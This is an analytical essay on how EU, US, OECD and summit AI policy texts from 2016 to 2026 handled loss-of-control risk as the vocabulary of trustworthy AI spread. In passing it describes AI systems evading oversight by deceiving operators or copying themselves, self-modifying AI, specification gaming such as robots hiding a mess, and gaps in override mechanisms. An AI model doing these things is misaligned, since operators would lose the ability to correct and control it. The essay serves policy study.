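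Smuha writes that the split often cut across stakeholder groups, which fits the report of academic opposition, though she names nobody. She adds that the public comments on the draft were as divided as the members. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists both Metzinger and Floridi. If AlgorithmWatch is right, two of the group's few philosophers were on opposite sides, so appointing more ethicists would not necessarily have saved the passage.

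AlgorithmWatch is wrong, however, that the section on long-term risk "disappeared completely". A paragraph and a footnote remain, and AlgorithmWatch itself quotes the footnote. Dignum and Floridi both signed even though these mentions remained, so if they did make the reported threat, either they accepted a compromise or they demanded less than the removal of every mention. The surviving text fits Smuha's account better, since the group kept the request for assessments, which members widely accepted, and moved only the disputed scenarios to the footnote.

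Supporters of the passage tried to save it, or at least to strengthen the text. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about extreme risks from AI, was not a member of the group but had commented on the December draft. He reports that he and Metzinger worked together on some passages towards the end, but that none of this work reached the final version. He doesn't specify the subject, but his own interests and his reference to Metzinger's complaint about long-term risks suggest that the passages dealt with those risks.

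In all these accounts, the members disagreed about whether general AI was a realistic prospect. Nobody says that the passage had to be removed because it did not suit a document about trustworthy AI. This is evidence against the idea that the topic was dropped because of the new vocabulary itself, although a group that wanted its text to inspire trust may have found the sceptics' position easier to accept.

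### Whether AI can be trustworthy

In an April 2019 op-ed, partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy government or company with good, robust AI will simply behave unethically more effectively. He concluded that the phrase was really about developing future markets.

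The group answers that the term covers the people and processes around a system as well as the machine. This resolves the objection's point about language but only part of its substance. A developer can test a face recognition system for accuracy and security, but those tests don't show how the police force that buys it will use it, so someone also has to assess the police force.

Another member, Gry Hasselbalch, remembers the choice of words quite differently. In *Culture by design* (2020), she recounts that the working title was "Trusted AI" and that the group changed it to "Trustworthy AI" at her suggestion. People can trust a product that does not deserve it, and the new title was meant to require developers to build in the qualities that would justify trust. Hasselbalch co-founded DataEthics.eu, an organisation that promotes ethical uses of data, so she had her own cause to advance.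 Long-term risk plays no part in her account, in which the group was mainly trying to define a European alternative to American and Chinese ways of handling data.

Metzinger later became more favourable to the term. In April 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, repeated the conceptual objection in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, but called the continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". In 2021, he told the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right and that trustworthy technology could give Europe a selling point against American and Chinese competitors, which is close to the commercial reasoning he had attacked in 2019.

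### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. AlgorithmWatch reported that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. The suspension fits the charge of ethics washing. Pachl, who shared responsibility for the policy recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, expected a difficult negotiation because DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. The suspension did delay the discussion of laws, but the group had nine months for the guidelines and little longer for the recommendations, so the tight deadline is as good an explanation as a deliberate attempt to delay regulation.

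Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, co-written by group member Fanny Hidvegi, makes part of the same complaint. The digital rights organisation praised the guidelines for basing ethics on human rights, but warned that too much attention to ethics could distract from enforceable law, and it asked the Commission to set red lines. It also thought that the guidelines, in discussing robustness, had missed the link between scandals at large technology companies and the advertising model that makes them profitable. Its complaints did not include loss of control, and neither did those AlgorithmWatch reported from Pachl, who wanted action on product safety, data protection and liability.

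Smuha argues that critics who wanted binding guidelines should have complained to the Commission, because it had asked for non-binding ones. When commenters said they suspected ethics washing, the group set up a small legal task force to remove anything in the draft that might support that suspicion. Smuha also notes that nobody had declared a moratorium on new laws, and that the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised legislation on AI within 100 days of taking office.

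Floridi argues that ethics can help shape new laws and give guidance where there are none. He admits that the guidelines are not very original, but with more than 70 other frameworks available, he fears a "supermarket of principles" in which companies choose whatever justifies their present behaviour. He thinks one authoritative European standard makes this harder. In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrea Renda, another member, praised the plan to test the principles in a large pilot. Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group and says the company never interfered.

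The ethics guidelines did not replace regulation, so the strongest form of the charge has proved wrong. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, later than von der Leyen had promised, and according to EUobserver the proposal used five of the seven requirements. It is harder to say whether the guidelines delayed regulation, since nobody knows when the Commission would have acted without them.

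Even in his angriest article, Metzinger called the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, though also "a compromise of which I am not proud". He told university leaders much the same, as Times Higher Education reported, and asked the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. Universities would have received much of that money, and he represented the European University Association in the group. He is the main source for both disputes and was competing with industry for influence over the subject, though this doesn't make his testimony false.

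### Gaps in the record

Most of the detailed testimony comes from people who were unhappy with the result. Members who were content had less reason to give interviews, and some of the people critics accuse declined to answer. The defenders also had a stake in the result, because Smuha had coordinated the work and Floridi and Renda had helped write the text they praised. Most of the 52 members do not appear in any of these accounts.

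Some official records are public. Hasselbalch cites minutes of the first meeting, in June 2018, and a report on a workshop that September, but both are too early to cover what happened to the long-term passage after December. The group also published a summary of the comments on its draft and of its responses to them. None of the members' accounts of the two disputes cites minutes of the meeting where the decision was made. For the long-term passage, a record of the final meeting, on 18 and 19 March 2019, would be the most useful, because members were still arguing about general AI in its last hour.

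## US federal documents from 2016 to 2026

In the United States, officials wrote about loss of control before "trustworthy AI" became a common policy term. The government's AI research plan is the best material for comparing federal documents from before and after that change. The Obama administration published the plan in October 2016, the Trump administration revised it in 2019, and the Biden administration revised it again in 2023. Each version has a "Strategy 4" titled "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems".

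### The research plan of 2016

The first version of the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks. The plan called for AI systems to be "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy", so "trustworthy" was already part of US safety policy. It gave four reasons why this is difficult: AI systems work in surroundings too complicated to test completely, systems that keep learning after release may behave unpredictably, programmers may specify the wrong goal, and people respond to the systems in different ways.

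The planners asked for research in five areas, the last of which was "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". There they considered "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and named four lines of research:

- self-monitoring, in which the design includes a check that the system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- confinement, to prevent the release of a system while people are still evaluating it
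- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend
- value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification"

The last of these is the most demanding. Let P(n) mean that version n of a program has the goals its designers intended. An engineer would have to prove P(0), and also that P(n) implies P(n+1) for every n, so that a program with the right goals only writes a successor with the right goals. The second step is harder because it concerns programs nobody has written yet.

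The 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan draws on work by people worried about extreme risks. It cites a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence, and its strategy on ethics quotes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It also names specific lines of work on the danger of self-improving AI. When the EU's expert group described that danger in December 2018, it asked only for research to reduce uncertainty.

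### The White House's view of superintelligence

The White House published a companion report on AI policy in the same month. In it, a committee of federal officials described a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of superintelligent machines and may become extinct. The committee concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The main passages appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how to keep AI with superhuman abilities safe.

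The committee reasoned that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not these fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

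The argument depends on the extent to which work on present problems helps with later ones. Some of it probably does, since better methods for testing a driverless car may also help test a more general system. But such tests do not provide a way to confine a system that can rewrite itself, which is presumably why the research plan listed confinement separately.

MIRI nevertheless called the report "very promising" because the committee had acknowledged the risk and recommended long-term research. Bill Hibbard, who published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on transparency and openness.

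The White House had also held a workshop on safety and control in June 2016 and asked for public comments. The comments MIRI selected show much the same disagreement that later divided the EU's expert group. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, including how to ensure that people can halt a highly capable system in an emergency and how to keep learning algorithms behaving as intended "when the feedback signal becomes sparse or disappears". The EU's expert group used very similar words in its December 2018 draft and removed them four months later.

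Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought that people who feared "rogue AI" misunderstood the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and school debating clubs. Stephen Smith, writing for the scientific society AAAI, took a middle position. He wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, but said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that losing control of AI "is no different from" losing control of other autonomous systems. On this view, treating loss of control as part of general safety engineering does not displace a separate concern.

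MIRI chose comments about safety or long-term outcomes, so its selection is not evidence of how common each opinion was. The comments show that officials heard the case for and against long-term safety research in 2016. The decision to give superintelligence little weight in policy therefore came before the EU, the OECD or US agencies organised their AI policy around trust.

### The 2019 update

In September 2018, officials asked for comments on the 2016 plan and received nearly 50. The National Science & Technology Council (2019) reported in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* that a common theme among them was trustworthy AI, including fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Nobody had asked the council to remove any of the strategies, so it kept the old text of Strategy 4 and added a new passage above it, "Creating robust and trustworthy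 AI systems".

The new passage is mainly about attackers, who can fool a system with altered inputs, corrupt its training data, or extract private information from it. The council admitted that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive". The strategy ends with the 2016 paragraph on long-term safety, repeated word for word.

The council also added material relevant to loss of control. It called for methods for the safe "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI", and said these must keep up with the systems' capabilities. It also asked for new metrics and "control frameworks" for increasingly powerful systems. These additions resemble the sentences the EU's expert group added in April 2019, which linked safety measures to a system's capabilities.

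One sentence in the new passage may show absorption. The council suggested that engineers of trustworthy AI could borrow from safety engineering in other fields, where engineers had learned to deal with "potential misbehavior" in autonomous systems. Smith had made almost the same suggestion for AAAI in 2016, but with the phrase "loss of control" instead of "potential misbehavior". AAAI (2018) commented on the plan again before the update, so the idea may have come from AAAI. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, since researchers often made this recommendation.

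The 2019 update added the vocabulary of trust and kept the paragraph on self-improving AI, which is evidence against the claim that this vocabulary by itself displaces long-term safety. However, the council made its changes by adding new passages above the old ones, so the paragraph's presence shows only that nobody removed it.

### The 2023 update

The Biden administration rewrote the plan in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which the new text mentions. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) says it includes "relevant text" from the earlier plans. Because officials were now choosing what to keep, an omission is more informative in 2023 than it would have been in 2019.

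In Strategy 4, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is more direct about the danger than either of its predecessors. Among the remaining long-term risks, it lists an "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence and names self-modifying AI as one way it might come about. It also lists the risk that AI becomes so entangled with daily life that it causes large social or environmental problems nobody can predict, and the risk of "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets but avoids the task people wanted it to do. The plan describes all these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research.

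But they left out the heading on long-term safety and all four lines of research.

| Strategy 4 | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trustworthy" | One of three aims for AI systems | Also in the heading of the new passage | In the plan's summary of the strategy |
| Heading on long-term safety and value alignment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-improving AI | Yes | Yes, same paragraph | Yes, as "self-modifying AI" |
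| Four lines of research | Yes | Yes, same paragraph | No |
| "Existential risk" | No | No | Yes |
| Confinement or containment | Confinement | Both | Neither |
| Systems that pursue the wrong goal | "Goal misspecification" | "Goal misspecification" | "Specification gaming" |

The old and new paragraphs are each roughly 90 words long, but officials replaced a research agenda with a description of risks. A scientist seeking a grant for value learning could cite that term from a federal plan in 2016, but by 2023 could cite only a general need for more research on existential risk. Elsewhere in the strategy, the council's call for methods of "containment" similarly became a call for methods of "monitoring", which can reveal that a system is misbehaving but does not stop it.

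The deletion looks less deliberate alongside the other changes, because all five headings from 2016 disappeared when officials reorganised the strategy into two parts, one on building safe AI and one on securing it. But the other topics kept more of their practical content. Defence against attacks received its own part, and officials still named formal verification as a method worth developing. They mentioned alignment only once, among the open questions of AI security, where they asked for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment".

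They also treated specification gaming as a long-term risk, although engineers had described it as a practical problem years earlier. In 2016 Alex Kozak of X, Google's sister company for experimental projects, told the White House about cleaning robots that might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. He considered this one of the right problems to study for "better and safer real-world products".

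It is unclear who asked for the reference to existential risk. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the plan in 2022, and most of them referred to Strategy 4 or Strategy 3 (ethics and law), according to the introduction to the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), archived by AGORA. One commenter was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies the largest threats to civilisation. Its *RFI Response* (2022) warned that "prospects for catastrophic harm" might grow as people used AI in agriculture and as general-purpose systems spread. The warning did not mention self-modifying AI, and the response mainly asked for safety research that keeps up with the technology.

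The 2023 plan also makes heavy use of the language of trust and responsibility. Officials added "responsible" to the title of Strategy 1, which had previously been about long-term investment in AI research. Strategy 4 first referred to existential risk in the version that used this supposedly competing vocabulary most. The more plausible sign of displacement is that the plan gives the risk a stronger name but drops the list of research tasks for it.

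### Executive orders from 2019 to 2023

Presidents used the language of trust mainly to encourage adoption. In his February 2019 order, Donald Trump sought to foster public trust and confidence in AI so that Americans could get its full benefit. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* reports that he repeated the aim of "public trust and confidence" in December 2020. This second order set principles for how agencies buy and use AI outside national security and defence. The principles required AI to be lawful, accurate and safe, among other things, and its benefits to outweigh its risks.

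Under the 2020 order's one provision on control, agencies should keep ways to deactivate AI applications whose results were inconsistent with their intended use. That makes sense for a benefits agency with a faulty fraud detector, but it is less useful against a system that can copy itself or hide what it is doing. The order also exempted defence uses, including some in which a failure of control could do the most damage.

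*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Joe Biden's October 2023 order published in the Federal Register, prioritized safety. It defined dual-use foundation models as powerful models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. For example, they could make it much easier to create weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control or oversight through deception. Companies that developed such models had to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. Until officials set a better technical threshold, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

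The order created a legal duty for companies related to loss of control, which the research plans had never done. Companies only had to report, so they could comply while building a dangerous model. But the order shows that officials could put "trustworthy" in a title and also write a definition that covers machines evading human control.

### The end of the safety vocabulary in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed a new one three days later. Its stated policy, as quoted in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, was to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The policy statement contains neither "safe" nor "trustworthy". In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National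 Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described the revoked order as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had set up the institute within NIST to test advanced models. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still test commercial models, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation by other governments.

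Officials dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the work on catastrophic misuse under the name "security". Loss of control over AI systems fits less easily under security because it does not require an enemy and is harder to demonstrate in advance than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

The administration still addressed the subject in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which states that developers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and recommends making the same topics a priority in the next national research plan. It is more specific on this research than the Biden administration's plan of 2023, although it focuses mainly on reliable military use. It also tells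 NIST to remove from its AI risk framework references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, topics that the broader trustworthy AI agenda had brought in.

### Security, self-regulation and "Super Intelligence" in 2026

Federal testing expanded in 2026. The consulting firm EY reports that in May the renamed centre announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their new models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order Trump issued in June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and praises "responsible AI adoption". The order still uses the word "responsible" after the change of government, but to describe the spread of AI, not to set a condition on it.

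The June order also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and deciding which count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Most of the earlier documents lacked a real test of a dangerous capability like this one. The process measures what a model could do in a cyberattack, but a model may score highly and still remain under its operators' control. Outsiders also have little way to judge the government's work. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary testing framework in August and had not published it.

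On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the new term, "Super Intelligence", as the government's preferred wording for official documents and communications. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

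This is the most literal case of one vocabulary replacing another, and it is unrelated to trust. In 2016, the White House committee used "super-intelligent" to describe machines that people might be unable to understand or control. If agencies follow the new order, "superintelligence" will also refer to systems such as spam filters. Officials will need another term for the specific danger the committee described, and a search of federal documents for "superintelligence" will no longer return mainly passages about that danger.

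Technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House on the same day. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) calls it a voluntary safety pact, while Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports. One is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, but a company that misses this deadline breaks no law because the accord is not binding.

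### Programmes and money

The research plans had limited power over spending. In his letter introducing the 2019 update, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, wrote that it did not define research agendas for individual agencies. The update did list programmes that agencies had started under Strategy 4 since 2016, which makes it possible to check what they did with the safety heading:

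| Agency | Programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Guidance on automated vehicles, October 2018 | Product safety |
| IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies | SAILS and TrojAI, December 2018 | Attacks on AI systems |
| DARPA | GARD, February 2019 | Deception of AI systems by attackers |
| Department of Defense | Commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety" | Military use |

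None of these was for long-term safety topics such as self-improving AI, confinement or value learning, although the paragraph on long-term safety had been in the plan for almost three years by then. By contrast, the National Science Foundation made trustworthy AI a theme for its AI institutes in 2019, and the White House told agencies to include it among their research priorities for the 2024 budget.

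Some money later went to safety research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker that also supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. The programme's first grants, about $11 million in total, were for work on machine-learning systems that engineers can show to be safe with high confidence. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. These sums were modest, but they were designated for "safety" at a time when official documents were using the language of trust. Agencies may also have funded relevant work under other names, since a project on how robots learn what people want could appear in a budget as robotics.

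### What the United States adds to the European evidence

Within a few months, the EU's expert group adopted the title "trustworthy AI" and cut its passage on long-term risk, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the members' disagreement about general AI. The two are easier to separate in the US documents. Officials gave superintelligence a low priority in 2016 and started no listed programme on long-term safety in the next three years. The greater emphasis on trust in 2019 therefore cannot explain the early lack of follow-through, although it may have helped to prolong it.

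After January 2025, the US government stopped using much of the trustworthy AI vocabulary, and within five months it also removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute. This suggests that the vocabulary had not been the main obstacle to safety language, since "safety" should otherwise have become more prominent. Europe provides no such test because it kept the vocabulary. Critics of regulation in the US treated trust and safety as parts of one agenda and replaced both with dominance, innovation and security. The Action Plan did recommend research on control, but as a way to make AI dependable enough for the armed forces to use.

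## OECD principles, EU-US agreements and summit declarations

Governments also issued joint texts on AI, which reused the same few words. These texts can be used to test the claim that trust words displace "safety". If the claim is right, the two should not have become more prominent together in 2023, and trust words should have replaced "safety" when it became less prominent in 2025.

### The OECD principles of 2019

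The OECD wrote its AI principles at almost the same time as the EU's expert group wrote its guidelines. More than 50 specialists met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the result on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines appeared. The original text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" and promotes a "human-centric approach". Its preamble gives a commercial purpose as well as an ethical one, since governments hoped companies would compete on trustworthiness. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

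In 2019, OECD Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", required AI systems to work properly throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". Those who build and run the systems were to keep records of data and decisions and to manage risks at each stage. Safety here means product safety. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, points out that consumer protection law already identifies unreasonable safety risks, and gives cars and home appliances as examples.

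The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system was also narrow. It covered machines that work towards "human-defined objectives", so it did not clearly include systems that pursue aims nobody gave them.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover "explicit or implicit objectives" and noted that some systems continue to adapt after release. The OECD wanted the definition to be technically accurate and to include generative AI. The revised definition also covers systems that learn goals in training that their designers never specified, a central concern in AI safety research.

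The larger revision followed on 3 May 2024. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, counts three new provisions, two of them in principle 1.4.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to avoid | "Unreasonable safety risk" | Unreasonable safety "and/or security" risks |
| Overriding, repairing or shutting down systems | Nothing | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour |
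| Reliable information | Nothing | Mechanisms to protect it, where technically feasible |
| Record-keeping and risk management | In principle 1.4 | Moved to principle 1.5, on accountability |
| Human control (principle 1.2) | "Capacity for human determination" | "Capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |

The clause on overriding systems applies before any harm has happened, and "undesired behaviour" is broad enough to include a model that deceives its operators. But the OECD did not say who should provide the override mechanisms, although principle 1.5 makes "AI actors", meaning the people and organisations that develop or operate AI, responsible for keeping records. The OECD also did not ask anyone to check that an override would work on a system capable of getting round it.

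OECD (2024), a report to the organisation's governing council dated 24 April 2024, proposed the clause "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It cites Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as one place where governments had discussed this risk. Concern about loss of control thus led to a new provision in the best-known international text on trustworthy AI.

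The final principle leaves out this explanation, however, and does not mention loss of control. In its public announcement, the OECD described the change as "addressing safety concerns". Someone who reads only the final text could think the rule is about faulty machines. The revised principle 1.5 also lists safety among the risks to human rights, alongside security and privacy. Both changes are examples of absorption, though the first also gave the topic a practical requirement it had not had before.

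How governments apply the principle is less clear. The April 2024 report cites examples of how countries carry out principle 1.4, including impact assessments in Canada and Mexico, a national data inventory in Türkiye, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. All of these predate the override clause, so they cannot show whether anyone has acted on it. Governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures. They named cyberattacks and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but the figures on risks come from only seven respondents.

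### The OECD's work on future risks

The OECD had taken extreme risks from AI seriously before the Bletchley summit. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it held a closed workshop as part of a project on "Emerging Global Existential Risks". The eleven outside specialists it invited came from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and several institutes that study extreme risks. According to OECD (2023), they agreed that AI could produce critical and potentially existential risks and that these deserved governments' attention. They also noted that nobody had robust methods for aligning AI systems with their users' goals or with human values.

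The OECD had picked people who already worked on long-term risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. But the workshop's staff presented the existential risk project alongside their work on assessing trustworthy AI and did not treat the two as competing. The participants connected present and future problems, citing "reward hacking", a form of specification gaming, as a small version of what worries researchers who study more general AI.

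In April 2023 the OECD set up an expert group on AI futures. According to a summary of one of its meetings (OECD, 2024), the group collected 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, then reduced each list to ten. The OECD published the resulting report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, in November 2024.

The published list has no separate entry for loss of control. The closest entry is "misaligned objectives", which the OECD's *AI's potential futures* illustrates with software that reads job applications and repeats past discrimination. The entry adds that more autonomous systems could have "possible catastrophic consequences". The example suits officials who know about discrimination law, but it makes the danger look like a familiar problem of biased data. The policy list is more specific and includes public money for alignment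 research, international standards to stop companies from racing ahead unsafely, and "red lines" for unacceptable uses, the term that the EU's expert group had dropped in 2018.

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, from a halt in progress to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks. In the fastest scenario, which includes superintelligence as a variant, AI systems work towards broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. The paper treats all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities, whereas the EU's expert group had remarked in 2019 that many people considered superintelligence unrealistic.

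### The EU-US roadmap and its list of terms

The EU and the United States set up their Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy. In December 2022, the council published a plan for joint work on AI, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*. The two sides planned three expert groups, one each for shared terms, standards and tools, and risk monitoring. They wanted common definitions of terms including "trustworthy", "risk", "harm", "risk threshold", "robustness" and "safety".

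The roadmap's terms were broad enough to cover loss of control. It proposed a tracker for existing and emerging risks, including ones that new AI methods might create, and mentioned the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems", meaning abilities that appear without anyone planning them. Its long-term aims included forecasting risks.

But Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the council's influence limited because its decisions were not binding. *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's summary of a public meeting, states that the council would not produce standards. Consumer advocates worried that it might still have too much influence. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that a narrow shared definition of "bias"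 could leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers, and argued that legislators should define such terms. A shared definition of "safety" that covered only accidents could similarly leave out other harms that EU law covers.

The first list of terms in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* had 65 entries. NTIA, a US government agency, dates the list to 31 May 2023 in its *Glossary of Terms*. According to the document's introduction, the two sides' understanding "is based on the term 'Trustworthy AI'". Experts chose terms that were essential to a risk-based approach and would help cooperation, and left out those that lawmakers were still debating.

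Two of the six experts named in the second edition, Gry Hasselbalch and Andrea Renda, had been members of the EU's expert group. Their definition of trustworthy AI combines the EU's three components with the characteristics in the US NIST risk framework, one of which is "safe".

The experts asked for comments between 27 October and 24 November 2023, a period that included the Bletchley summit. They received 34 contributions and published the second edition in April 2024. In the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, they added 13 terms and amended 24. The 37 new or amended entries cover safety unevenly:

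- Attacks on AI systems have three entries: adversarial machine learning, data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and evasion (disguising an input so that the system misclassifies it).
- Unreliable or obscure results appear as confabulation, data leakage and opacity.
- Human control appears under "autonomy", which distinguishes systems with a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.
- Loss of control, alignment, containment, catastrophic risk and systemic risk have no entry among the 37.

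The entry on autonomy does not describe a system that escapes its operators' control, because a human "out of the loop" is a design choice. The entry on reinforcement learning explains that a reward function represents the system's goal, but no new or amended entry explains what happens when the reward represents the wrong goal.

The rule against terms still under debate explains some of the gaps in 2023. It explains less in 2024, when the experts took definitions of "deep fake" and "training data" from the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament had just approved. They did not add "systemic risk", which the same text defined. The EU and the United States had both signed a declaration about catastrophic harm in the middle of the comment period, yet the experts added no term for it to the joint technical vocabulary. Among the international documents, the list is the clearest case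 of a lack of follow-through. The experts may have preferred terms with settled definitions, which "loss of control" did not have.

### The summits of 2023 and 2024

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They affirmed in one sentence that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration also covers fairness, bias and privacy.

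The texts from the Seoul summit of May 2024 are more precise about loss of control. Leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and referred to human-centric AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the same governments agreed to make the work of their publicly backed safety institutes compatible. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then issued a longer statement, which China did not sign. They listed ways a model might evade human oversight, such as deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

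They also committed to identifying thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", as quoted in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*. A threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which more safeguards are necessary. For example, governments might decide that a company must stop and add protections once its model copies itself to an outside computer in a test. Such a rule would make part of the risk of losing control measurable, though it would miss a model that could copy itself but did not do so in the test.

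After Seoul, the OECD consulted the public and surveyed 166 experts on how to set such thresholds. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the results but still describes the appropriate thresholds as unclear.

### Paris and the turn away from safety

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted wider access to the technology, less concentrated markets, good jobs and lower energy use. They listed "safe" among other adjectives, including "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". The signatories acknowledged the earlier summits and the commitments made there, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

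The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement, but their objections differed. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The US government gave no comparable explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

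A few days later, on 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus gave up subjects from the trustworthy AI agenda and made catastrophic misuse more central to its work. It also continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research with partners in several countries. The US government had made a similar change to its own institute in June 2025.

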